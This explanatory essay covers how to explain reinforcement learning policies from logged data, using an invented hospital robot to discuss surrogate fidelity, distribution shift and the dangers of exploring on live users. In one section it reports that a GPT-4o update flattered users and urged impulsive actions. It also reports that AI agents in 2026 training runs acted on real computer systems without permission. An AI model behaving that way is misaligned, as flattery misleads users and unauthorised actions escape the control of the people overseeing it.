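# Explaining reinforcement learning policies from logged interaction data

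## What it means to explain a policy from its logs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its picture of the situation and picks again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a small problem, the policy can be a table that anyone can read. For larger problems, it is usually a neural network, and reading its many numerical weights does not reveal why the agent picks one action over another.

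Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons for what a policy does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Many of the field's methods are experimental: a researcher runs the agent, interferes with it and watches what changes. Sometimes such experiments can't be allowed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy and would refuse to use a half-trained one. Treatment histories of real patients already exist, however, and the paper discusses how to learn a policy from such data. Someone who wants to explain a policy faces much the same restriction, and has to find out how much they can explain from the logs alone.

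### A delivery robot and its log

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines along its corridors. (The robot is invented, and so are its numbers.) At the start of each stretch of corridor it measures how wet the floor is, on a scale from 0 to 1, checks for a warning sign, and sets off either slow or fast. The hospital scores a fast stretch at 2 points, a slow one at 1, and any stretch with a slip at −20. Three deliveries might leave this log:

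| Delivery | Stretch | Floor wetness | Warning sign | Speed | Slip | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | no | fast | no | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | yes | slow | no | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | no | fast | no | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | yes | slow | no | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | no | fast | no | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.38 | no | fast | yes | −20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | yes | slow | no | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.04 | no | fast | no | 2 |

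The *state* $s_t$ is the information the robot acts on at step $t$, here the wetness reading and whether there is a sign. The *action* $a_t$ is the speed, and the *reward* $r_t$ is the number in the last column. One delivery is an episode, and its *trajectory* $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ can make later rewards count for less. Deliveries are short, so we can set $\gamma = 1$, which gives returns of 5, −17 and 3 for the three deliveries.

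A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, and we write that action as $\pi(s)$. The *log* $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed record of interactions, and the *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$ is whatever produced the actions in it, such as a neural network or a person. If there is an opaque policy to explain, we call it the *teacher*, $\pi_T$. The teacher may or may not be the behaviour policy. For example, a hospital may have a log of porters steering by remote control and want to explain the network that replaced them.

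Of all the columns in the table, only the speed is the policy's doing. The sensor readings come from the building, and the slips come from physics and luck. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory (leaving out the rewards) as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ gives the chances of each next state after an action. The policy is one factor among three, but because $T$ depends on the action, a change of policy also changes which states turn up later. A log is therefore a sample of the states that $\pi_\beta$ ran into. Another policy, or another building, may run into different ones, and the name for that difference between log and deployment is distribution shift.

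The *value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. In delivery 2, the robot slipped on a damp floor without a sign. If a fast robot slips on such floors one time in ten, its expected reward for that stretch is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$, against 1 for a slow robot that never slips, so "slow" has the higher $Q$ as long as the rest of the delivery goes the same way. The one-in-ten rate is made up, and the log contains only one damp floor, which the robot did not cross slowly. Levine and colleagues call questions about actions other than the recorded ones counterfactual queries, and they place them at the centre of *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm must learn a reward-seeking policy from a fixed $\mathcal{D}$ with no further contact with the environment. *Behaviour cloning* avoids these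 questions by learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, whether or not the action was a good one.

### What the explainer has to work with

How much anyone can explain depends on what lies on the desk besides the log.

Explaining a policy is easiest when the explainer has a log and can also query the teacher, meaning that it can give the teacher any state and read off its choice without moving a robot. In the eight rows above, the robot goes slow exactly when there is a sign, which is also exactly when wetness exceeds 0.5, so the rows cannot separate the two. To tell them apart, the explainer can query the teacher with a wetness of 0.8 and no sign. If the teacher chooses "slow", the sign was not what mattered there. With enough such queries, the explainer can work out which inputs the teacher responds to and how closely a simpler rule matches it. Queries do not show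 the consequences of a choice, because the teacher returns only a speed, and whether the robot would then have slipped depends on the floor.

Without the teacher, the explainer has only the log. The vendor may keep the controller secret, or the policy may have been a person. The explainer can still report what the behaviour policy did in the recorded states, look for short rules that reproduce it, and test those rules on held-back rows. But the explainer can't tell whether the policy responded to the sign or the wetness unless the log happens to contain a wet floor without a sign, or a dry floor with one. Hidden confounders are a worse problem, because more rows of the same kind don't fix it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies these confounders, which influence both the action and the outcome but are missing from the data. In Shao's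 example, air fares and ticket sales rise together in the holiday season, so an algorithm that sees only prices and sales may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Shao also treats the case of an expert who can observe part of what the log leaves out. A porter who slows down on hearing a cleaning machine round the corner is such an expert. The log doesn't record sound, so any rule fitted to it will wrongly attribute the porter's decision to the wetness or the sign.

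A third kind of access is to the log on which the teacher was trained. With this log, the explainer can attempt *attribution*, which means identifying the recorded experiences on which a learned decision depends. For example, would the robot still slow down on damp floors if the slip in delivery 2 had never been in the data? A log of the finished robot at work cannot be used for attribution, however long it is, because those deliveries had no part in the training. The training log does not always survive. An agent that learns online, alternating between acting and learning, commonly keeps its experience in a buffer of limited size, and in the generic algorithm that Levine and colleagues describe, new transitions replace old ones. A policy trained offline is easier to trace because its training data was in one fixed file from the beginning.

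These cases can overlap. Someone with the training log often has the teacher policy too, and can examine both what it responds to and which episodes led it to respond that way.

### What comes out at the other end

The word "explanation" covers several different products, and they can fail in different ways.

A *surrogate* is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to a policy's decisions. It can describe the policy incorrectly. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, and half of them use decision trees.

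A policy that is readable by construction may also be a tree or a handful of rules, but it drives the robot itself, so there is no separate policy for it to misdescribe. It can still drive the robot badly, and it does not explain the old policy. Saulières finds 54 works of this type, though the count is somewhat inflated because it includes hierarchical policies designed for performance rather than readability.

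Attribution explains a policy by identifying influential episodes in the log, as in "the robot slows down on damp floors because of delivery 2". Using data points as explanations is familiar in machine learning, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) lists them beside textual and visual forms. In reinforcement learning, one such method attributes a decision to a cluster of training trajectories. The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) names as a limitation that the method allows only one cluster per attribution, which is awkward if a decision depends on two quite different kinds of experience.

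Finally, a behaviour summary selects from or condenses the agent's behaviour. It might show a supervisor five informative stretches of corridor out of ten thousand, or draw a graph of typical situations and the moves between them. Saulières describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that uses the agent's $Q$-values to pick out important states and shows each with the steps before and after it. Abstracted policy graphs, which merge similar states into the nodes of a diagram, need the policy and a value function as well as interaction data. An explainer with only a log would first have to estimate the $Q$-values, policy or value function that these methods require. A summary can also mislead if the stretches it shows are unrepresentative, even if everything in it is accurate.

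In a recent survey, Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. Another survey, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), sorts methods by whether they point to input features, critical moments, training data or the structure of the model. Neither survey classifies methods mainly by what the explainer has access to, although Cheng and colleagues make that distinction among methods that look for critical moments.

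### Fidelity, and how a readable rule can be false

The usual measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the teacher. For a surrogate $g$, a deterministic teacher and a list of states $U$,

$$F_U(g) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{s \in U} \mathbf{1}[\,g(s) = \pi_T(s)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The subscript matters. Without a stated set of states a fidelity figure means very little. Suppose the teacher goes slow above a wetness of 0.5 and ignores signs. The rule "slow if there is a sign" has a fidelity of 100% on the eight logged states. On a hundred stretches of which ten are wet and unsigned, and the rest resemble the log, it has 90%, and all the errors fall on the floors where a robot is likely to slip.

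The choice of average also affects the score. A rule that always predicts "fast" matches five of the eight decisions. In a hospital where the floors are dry 95% of the time, it would score 95% but miss every case that calls for caution. Balanced accuracy computes the success rate for each action and then averages those rates, instead of averaging over rows, so the rule scores 50% in both cases.

A random teacher can choose different actions given the same information. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which fits a small surrogate model to an agent built on a language model, therefore treats each recorded action as one draw from a distribution. It replays the teacher on the same information, measures how often a fresh draw repeats the recorded decision, and divides the surrogate's balanced accuracy by the teacher's own. The correction can be large. If the robot chooses "slow" on a damp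 floor with probability 0.8, a second draw matches the first with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so a surrogate that fails to match a third of the recorded choices there does about as well as the teacher would.

None of this shows that a high-fidelity rule gives the teacher's reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original everywhere could replace it, and that 90% agreement means a wrong explanation one time in ten. That seems right over all possible inputs, at least for a policy too complex to read. But perfect agreement is easy to get on a finite list of states, as the sign rule shows, so her more serious objection is that a model can reproduce nearly all of another's outputs while using entirely different features. Her example is COMPAS,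 a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations, and would prefer that people use readable models from the start.

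Fidelity to the teacher also differs from success at the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network's outputs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The 8% of variation that the surrogate missed included whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model. Fidelity can also vary within a dataset. On Eshbaugh's data on Californian house prices, it was about 0.65 in the middle of the income range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth. These examples involve single predictions rather than sequences of actions, but the argument applies to both.

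A surrogate that matches a policy on logged states can still behave differently when it chooses the actions, because those actions affect which states it encounters next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a decision tree with the neural pole-balancing controller it was fitted to. On identical offline states, the tree's actions closely track the controller's, but in coarser steps. When the tree controls the pole, it keeps it up but switches the force rapidly back and forth, so the pole swings between two limits, whereas the neural controller makes fine adjustments. Exact agreement is too strict a test for continuous actions, and *ORCAID* (2026) measures fidelity as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the policy's on test data. It separately reports how much reward the surrogate earns relative to the policy.

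A surrogate that matches the policy more closely also tends to be longer. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity and its fidelity, which eases when the surrogate has to describe only a small region. For example, the short rule "slow if wet" can be nearly exact for a hospital robot on the ground floor at night, but describing the same robot throughout the hospital may take forty rules.

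### Methods that need more than a log

Several well-known techniques require running the agent, in the world or in a simulator. DAgger, a standard procedure for training an imitator, lets the imitator act, collects the states it reaches, and obtains the right action for each. Levine and colleagues use it to show the benefit of collecting extra data. StateMask, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, trains a second network alongside the agent that substitutes random actions at certain moments and learns where this reduces the final reward least. The hospital robot would then sometimes move at a random speed on a floor that may be wet. LazyMDP gives the agent an additional "lazy" action, and the agent learns by interaction when to use it.

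Other methods for finding critical moments start from trajectories collected beforehand. EDGE fits a statistical model that links states to final reward, and AIRS estimates how much each state in a trajectory contributed to that reward. The Deep State Identifier learns to predict an episode's return, then masks parts of the episode to find which ones the prediction depends on. Cheng and colleagues warn that the quality of all three methods depends on the quality of the trajectories, and that they are of little help in assessing the importance of "unseen states".

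Researchers usually check such methods by disturbing the moments that an explanation marks as critical, running the agent, and measuring how far its reward falls. Cheng and colleagues also call the size of this fall "fidelity", but it is a different quantity from the agreement rate defined above. An explainer that has only a log cannot measure it directly.

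## Why trial and error on live users is unsafe

A reinforcement learning agent learns what its actions do by taking them. If the hospital robot has never driven fast over a wet floor, its value for doing so, $Q(\text{wet}, \text{fast})$, is a guess. The robot can correct that guess only by driving fast over a wet floor, so if doing so is harmful, it learns this by causing harm.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would avoid such trials, but it might never correct a wrong early guess. A robot that rated "fast" too low on dry floors would always move slowly there and never learn that it was too cautious. Learning algorithms therefore make the agent *explore*, meaning that it sometimes takes an action it does not rate highest. The simplest method picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the highest-rated action otherwise.

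### A hundred fast crossings

Suppose the robot already rates "slow" higher on wet floors, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. It has two speeds, so half of its random picks are fast, and on a wet floor it drives fast with probability

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.01.$$

Over 10,000 wet-floor decisions, that makes 100 fast crossings on average. If one in ten ends in a slip (the rate invented earlier for damp floors), there will be about ten slips. The slips barely lower the robot's score. The 9,900 slow crossings earn 9,900 points and the 100 fast ones lose 20 in total, so the robot scores 9,880 instead of the 10,000 it would earn without exploration. A hospital that watched only the average reward would see a 1.2% drop.

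The more serious a harm is, the more often someone has to risk it before trials can show that the risk is small enough. With a slip probability of $p$, a fast stretch is worth $2(1-p) - 20p = 2 - 22p$ points on average, which beats the 1 point for a slow stretch only if $p < 1/22$. Ten fast crossings without a slip would be weak evidence of this, because a robot that slips one time in ten still has a 35% chance of making them. To reject a slip rate of 1 in 22 at the usual 5% level, the robot would need 65 crossings in a row without a slip. If the hospital scored slips at −200 instead, the threshold would fall to 1 in 202 and the number of crossings would rise to 604.

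Better exploration rules need fewer trials. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) mentions Bootstrap DQN, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and acts on one of them at random. A robot using it would stop driving fast on wet floors once all its estimates were higher for driving slowly, whereas a robot following the 2% rule would never stop completely. But unless the designers build in a preference for driving slowly on wet floors, the estimates come to agree only because some crossings went badly.

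### Explanations that alter the policy

Some explanation methods carry the same risk. DAgger and VIPER, a related procedure that produces decision trees, both let a half-trained surrogate choose actions. If the surrogate followed the sign rule from the fidelity example, and one stretch in ten were wet and unsigned, it would cross 1,000 wet stretches at speed out of 10,000. The teacher's corrections would stop this much earlier, but the surrogate has to reach some of those stretches before it can learn from them.

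StateMask alters the policy on purpose, and the usual test of an explanation that marks critical moments is riskier still, because it disturbs the policy only at those moments. If the explanation marks wet floors, the tester randomises the robot's speed there, and half the crossings are fast. The robot then makes 100 fast crossings in 200 wet floors, as many as the exploring robot made in 10,000. The tester also treats a large fall in reward as a sign that the explanation is accurate. An accurate explanation picks out the moments when a wrong action does the most harm, so testing it does more harm than testing a less accurate one.

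In a simulator, none of this hurts anyone. Nor does querying a copy of the teacher.

### Patients, power plants and people online

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in real systems, and they write that exploratory actions on such systems "are rarely without consequence". They point out that real systems have no separate training environment, so the agent has to act reasonably while it is still learning. Levine and colleagues describe an online loop in which the latest version of the policy typically gathers the next batch of experience. If the policy treated patients, each partly trained version would be used on them.

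In medicine, the harm may also come late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a treatment's effects may become observable only hours or months later. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a month and tries an unproven dose on 1% of them, and the side effects take three months to appear. Thirty patients will have received the dose before the first results arrive. A better learning algorithm would not reduce that number, because it would have no results to learn from yet. To expose fewer patients in that time, the clinic would have to run the trial more slowly.

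Some harm is permanent. A simulator can reset a fallen pole for the next episode, but a patient's death from an allergic reaction cannot be undone. A discounted sum of rewards does not represent this difference. In the robot's scoring, 20 slow stretches offset one slip, regardless of who was in the way. A designer can instead forbid certain actions, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give limits on dosage and patients' allergies as examples of such constraints. This only prevents harms that the designer has thought of. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, which covers industrial controllers from Siemens, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) observe that complex industrial tasks are almost never completely testable, so engineers usually cannot flag every undesirable output.

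Hein and colleagues advise against using an online learner to control a power plant or a vehicle, because the agent starts from an arbitrary policy and improves it by trial and error. Levine and colleagues say that gathering data this way is also dangerous in autonomous driving.

Engineers can often move the exploration into a simulator, which Levine and colleagues call pragmatic and often effective for robots and cars. People are harder to simulate. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) chose data from real people over a simulation because a model of the user is likely to rely on wrong assumptions. For example, researchers once assumed that explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI's advice, but Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations generally do not.

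Trial and error carries risks even in recommender systems, which choose what a person sees next and where Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that some online experimentation is possible. Users may react late, and the system does not observe whether a user saw a recommendation or what the user was thinking, so the reward may not reflect the harm a recommendation does. Users also cannot refuse to take part in trials, because a random recommendation looks like any other. This lack of consent is a problem even if the expected harm is small.

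### When approval became a reward

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a very large number of users. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

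An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer scores $1 - 0.4w$ overall and the flattering one scores $0.8 + 0.1w$. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.4, even though neither signal has changed.

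OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given a new version with users given the old one, those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway on 24 and 25 April 2025, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", and began a full rollback on 28 April.

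The A/B test was a trial on live users, and it did not catch the problem. It measured how much people liked the model, and flattery tends to raise that measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A brief test is bad at detecting harm that develops over time. Even a small test can also reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test on 1% of them would reach 5 million.

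OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update before release, with a reward based on users' feedback. This was not exploration in the strict sense, because the model did not try random replies on users to learn from them. But as with exploration, OpenAI learned of the harm largely by watching what happened once people were using the model.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some reinforcement learning for weeks after agents acted on real computer systems without permission (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused again in September and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). These incidents happened in training and test runs, so they are evidence that trial and error can affect systems outside a test environment, but not that either company was using trial and error on its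 users.

### What a cautious log leaves out

Relying on old logs is also risky, because a system trained on them can repeat past harm. If porters always steered the robot fast past one ward, a robot trained on their logs by behaviour cloning would do the same, and the habit would appear as a rule in a surrogate fitted to that robot. In a real case, the GPT-4o update, training on user feedback probably made the model more agreeable, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

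Logs from careful systems also lack variety. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that when an agent cannot explore aggressively, its data cover very little of the state and action space. Suppose the robot's log contains 10,000 slow crossings of wet floors and no fast ones. If the true slip rate at high speed were only one in a hundred, a fast crossing would be worth 1.78 points, and the hospital would be losing 0.78 points on every wet stretch without knowing it. Medicines would arrive later than necessary, which can also hurt patients. An explainer using this log could show that the robot always slows down on wet floors, but not whether slowing down prevents slips.

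Someone therefore has to try the alternatives, and offline methods often depend on earlier trials. Hein and colleagues, for instance, did not let any of their methods explore on their benchmark, but an exploration policy had generated the recorded data.

Researchers can limit such trials and ask for people's consent. Buçinca and colleagues studied whether an AI should give someone making a decision no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on request. Their university's review board approved the study, and participants gave informed consent after reading a brief description. The instructions warned that the AI was still under development and prone to error. Each participant answered 33 questions about which of two sets of exercises suited a fictitious person. On 24 of the questions, the researchers varied the type of help more or less at random and made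 the AI's suggestion wrong a quarter of the time. A bad suggestion could lead a participant to a wrong answer, but no real person would do the exercises as a result.

The 142 participants in the analysis produced 3,408 decisions of this kind. The researchers defined 64 states based on factors such as the participant's knowledge of the task and liking for mental effort. With four types of help, there are 256 combinations of state and action, with an average of about 13 decisions each. A log from an AI that always gave a recommendation with an explanation would contain no data on the other three types.

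Buçinca and colleagues used this log to learn policies for choosing the type of help, and tested them in two further experiments with 316 and 964 people. The policies for accuracy made people's decisions significantly more accurate than the baselines did. The policy for teaching people the task did less well, beating the accuracy policy only among people who like mental effort less, and only in the first experiment. By examining the learned policies, the researchers also discovered that people in this group seldom ask for the AI's help when they have to request it. They could not have learned this from a log in which help always appeared automatically.

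The study's low-risk design made it less realistic. Its participants were members of the public who received $2.40 for judging invented cases, and they may not use advice the way a doctor would with a real patient.

Clinical trials involve higher stakes. Investigators randomly assign treatments to patients who have agreed to take part, normally when doctors do not know which treatment is better. An independent committee can often recommend stopping a trial if one group is doing badly. The hospital could borrow parts of this design for its robot. It could close a corridor at night to keep people out of the robot's way, wet the floor, and send the robot across at high speed 200 times with no medicines on board. At a slip rate of one in ten, it would see about 20 slips, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 6% to 15%. The whole interval lies above 1 in 22 (about 4.5%),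 so the hospital would have good evidence that slow is the better speed on wet floors.

Software companies can also ask for volunteers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch, in which interested users try a model and give direct feedback. Consent is harder to obtain when an agent's mistakes can harm bystanders. A car that is still learning to drive can endanger pedestrians who had no chance to agree to the risk, as well as passengers who did agree.

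## How a mismatch between log and deployment makes explanations wrong

A fidelity figure holds for the states on which someone measured it, and the policy in charge partly determines which states those are. A robot that takes the lift meets different floors from one that uses the service corridor. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d^t_\pi$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every action so far. Averaging over an episode of $H$ steps gives

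$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d^t_\pi(s),$$

which is the share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$. A log is a sample from $d_{\pi_\beta}$, taken in one building over one period. An explanation has to hold on the states of deployment, and these can differ from the logged ones for four reasons.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The log may come from a different policy than the one being explained. Suppose porters steered a hospital's robots by remote control and avoided the basement, where the floor floods. The network that replaced them takes the shortest route, which runs through the basement. An explainer who queries the network on the states in the porters' log can measure a surrogate's fidelity on those states exactly, but learns nothing about the network's behaviour in the basement. A network trained by behaviour cloning will also make mistakes that the porters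 never made and end up in positions their log does not contain. A supervisor is especially likely to want an explanation of what the network does in these cases.

The building or its users may have changed since the log was recorded. In the trajectory formula from the first section, the starting distribution $d_0$ or the transition probabilities $T$ are then different, while $\pi$ stays the same. A rule that correctly predicted the robot's speed in a given state still does, although some states come up more often than before. Statements about consequences are more likely to become false. If the hospital switches to a slippery floor wax, "the robot slows down because one fast crossing in ten ends in a slip" may no longer be true. The robot has no wax sensor, so it makes the same choices from the same readings, but those readings now go with a different risk. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note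 that a system with unobserved parts can equally be viewed as one whose behaviour changes over time.

The vendor may have updated the teacher. Suppose a surrogate had 97% fidelity to the old version, and the new version picks the other speed in 10% of the same states. The surrogate's fidelity to the new version is then between 87% and 93%, depending on how many of those states it already got wrong. The explainer has to query the new version to find the exact figure, because the old log contains only the old version's actions. A log that spans the update is worse, because it mixes two policies. If the old robot slowed down above a wetness of 0.5 and the new one slows down above 0.3, a tree fitted to the whole log may split on the delivery number, or on any other column that changed around the date of the update.

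Finally, the hospital may like the readable surrogate enough to let it choose actions in place of the original policy. The states reached in deployment then depend on the surrogate's actions, including its mistakes.

The surrogate's errors compound only in this last case. In the other three, the teacher chooses every action, so a wrong prediction by the surrogate doesn't change where the robot goes. If the surrogate is wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's states, it is wrong $\varepsilon H$ times per episode on average. A mismatch can make $\varepsilon$ much larger than it was on the log, but one error does not cause the next. A surrogate used only for explanation must therefore be faithful in the states its teacher meets in deployment, but not in states that only the surrogate would reach.

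### How far fidelity can fall

Suppose 95% of the stretches in a log have dry floors and 5% have wet ones, and a surrogate agrees with the teacher on 99% of the dry stretches and 60% of the wet ones. Its fidelity on the log is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.9705.$$

The hospital then moves the robot to a wing where 40% of the stretches are wet. If the agreement on each kind of floor stays the same, fidelity falls to

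$$0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.834.$$

The teacher and the surrogate are both unchanged. The surrogate always imitated the teacher poorly on wet floors, but the log contained too few wet floors for this to show in the average.

Given the two agreement rates, the same calculation works for any mix of floors. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling. But the rates are only estimates. With only 50 wet stretches in a log of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval around an agreement rate of 60% runs from about 46% to 74%, so fidelity in the new wing could be anywhere between 78% and 89%.

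Often the explainer has only the total. A vendor might report a fidelity of 97.05% without splitting it by floor. It is still possible to bound the error in deployment. Let $e(s)$ be 1 where surrogate and teacher disagree and 0 elsewhere, let $d_{\text{log}}$ and $d_{\text{dep}}$ be the distributions of states in the log and in deployment, and let $C$ be the largest value of $d_{\text{dep}}(s)/d_{\text{log}}(s)$ over all states. Then

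$$\sum_s d_{\text{dep}}(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s \frac{d_{\text{dep}}(s)}{d_{\text{log}}(s)}\,d_{\text{log}}(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_{\text{log}}(s)\,e(s).$$

The error in deployment is at most $C$ times the logged error. Wet floors are $0.40/0.05 = 8$ times as common in the new wing and dry floors $0.60/0.95 \approx 0.63$ times as common, so $C = 8$ (assuming that the wet floors are otherwise like the logged ones). The logged error was 2.95%, so the bound is $8 \times 2.95\% = 23.6\%$. The true deployment error is lower, at 16.6%, because about a third of the logged errors happened on dry floors, which are rarer in the new wing. If every logged error had been on a wet floor, the true error would have equaled the bound.

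The bound is useful only if the log includes all the conditions that occur in deployment. If the log contains no wet floors, the ratio for wet floors is 0.40 divided by zero, and $C$ is infinite. A surrogate with 99% fidelity on such a log could have any fidelity from 59.4% to 99.4% in the new wing, and another million rows from dry floors would not narrow the range.

Even with full coverage, $C$ grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a state consists of ten independent yes-or-no features, and each has one value that is twice as common in deployment as in the log. The state that combines these ten values is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as common in deployment, so the bound exceeds 100% once the logged error reaches 0.1%. The bound is most useful when the explainer can describe the change in a few broad categories, such as wet and dry.

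### Rules that the log cannot tell apart

Missing states also leave open which explanation is right. Suppose the cleaners put a sign beside every wet floor and removed it as soon as the floor was dry. The log then contains only two of the four combinations of floor and sign, and four rules fit it perfectly:

| Rule | Dry, no sign (logged) | Wet, sign (logged) | Wet, no sign (not logged) | Dry, sign (not logged) |
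|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow if wet | fast | slow | slow | fast |
| Slow if sign | fast | slow | fast | slow |
| Slow if wet or sign | fast | slow | slow | slow |
| Slow if wet and sign | fast | slow | fast | fast |

All four rules have a fidelity of 100%, however many rows the log has. With two actions, each unlogged combination doubles the number of rules that fit, so $m$ unlogged combinations leave $2^m$ rules. A preference for short rules eliminates the last two in the table and leaves a tie between "slow if wet" and "slow if sign". A program that fits decision trees will return one of them, and which one may depend on the order of the columns.

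The first section showed how the sign rule loses fidelity once some wet floors have no sign. Believing the wrong rule also leads to bad decisions. If the teacher responds to wetness, a supervisor who believes the sign rule might put out a sign to slow the robot near a crowded ward, but the robot would not slow down. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the teacher responds to signs and the supervisor believes "slow if wet", the supervisor may stop putting out signs, and the robot will cross wet floors without slowing down.

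As in the first section, a single made-up query to the teacher would settle this, but the log alone cannot. Influences missing from the log make the ambiguity worse. An honest explanation would include both rules and the states on which they differ.

A log is also ambiguous about the environment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes limited coverage as leaving a set of plausible environments that agree on the recorded data and differ beyond it. If the robot never drove fast over a wet floor, the log is consistent with both a hospital where doing so usually makes it slip and one where it is harmless, and querying the teacher can't show which is the real one.

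### When the surrogate drives

A rule can describe a policy well and still work badly as a replacement for it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers when to brake. A driver may respond to the traffic light, to pedestrians or to their own previous action, and drivers nearly always continue what they were doing a moment before. A learner that receives the previous action as input therefore comes to rely on it. Once it brakes by mistake, its previous action is braking, so it brakes again.

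Suppose the log records ten decisions a second, and the driver alternates between five seconds of braking and five seconds of accelerating. Out of every hundred decisions, 98 repeat the one before. The rule "repeat the last action" therefore has a fidelity of 98% on the log, on both the rows used for fitting and held-out rows. But if the rule controlled the car, it would repeat its first action forever.

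De Haan and colleagues (2019) attributed such failures to the learner misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree. They argue that nothing is hidden from the learner, because the data include all the earlier states and actions, and that a learner able to represent the expert would get the policy right with unlimited data covering every situation. They blame limited data, or a learner too simple to represent the expert. That seems the better diagnosis when nothing relevant is missing from the log. Explanations can still fail for these reasons, because the explainer's log is finite and its surrogate is deliberately simple.

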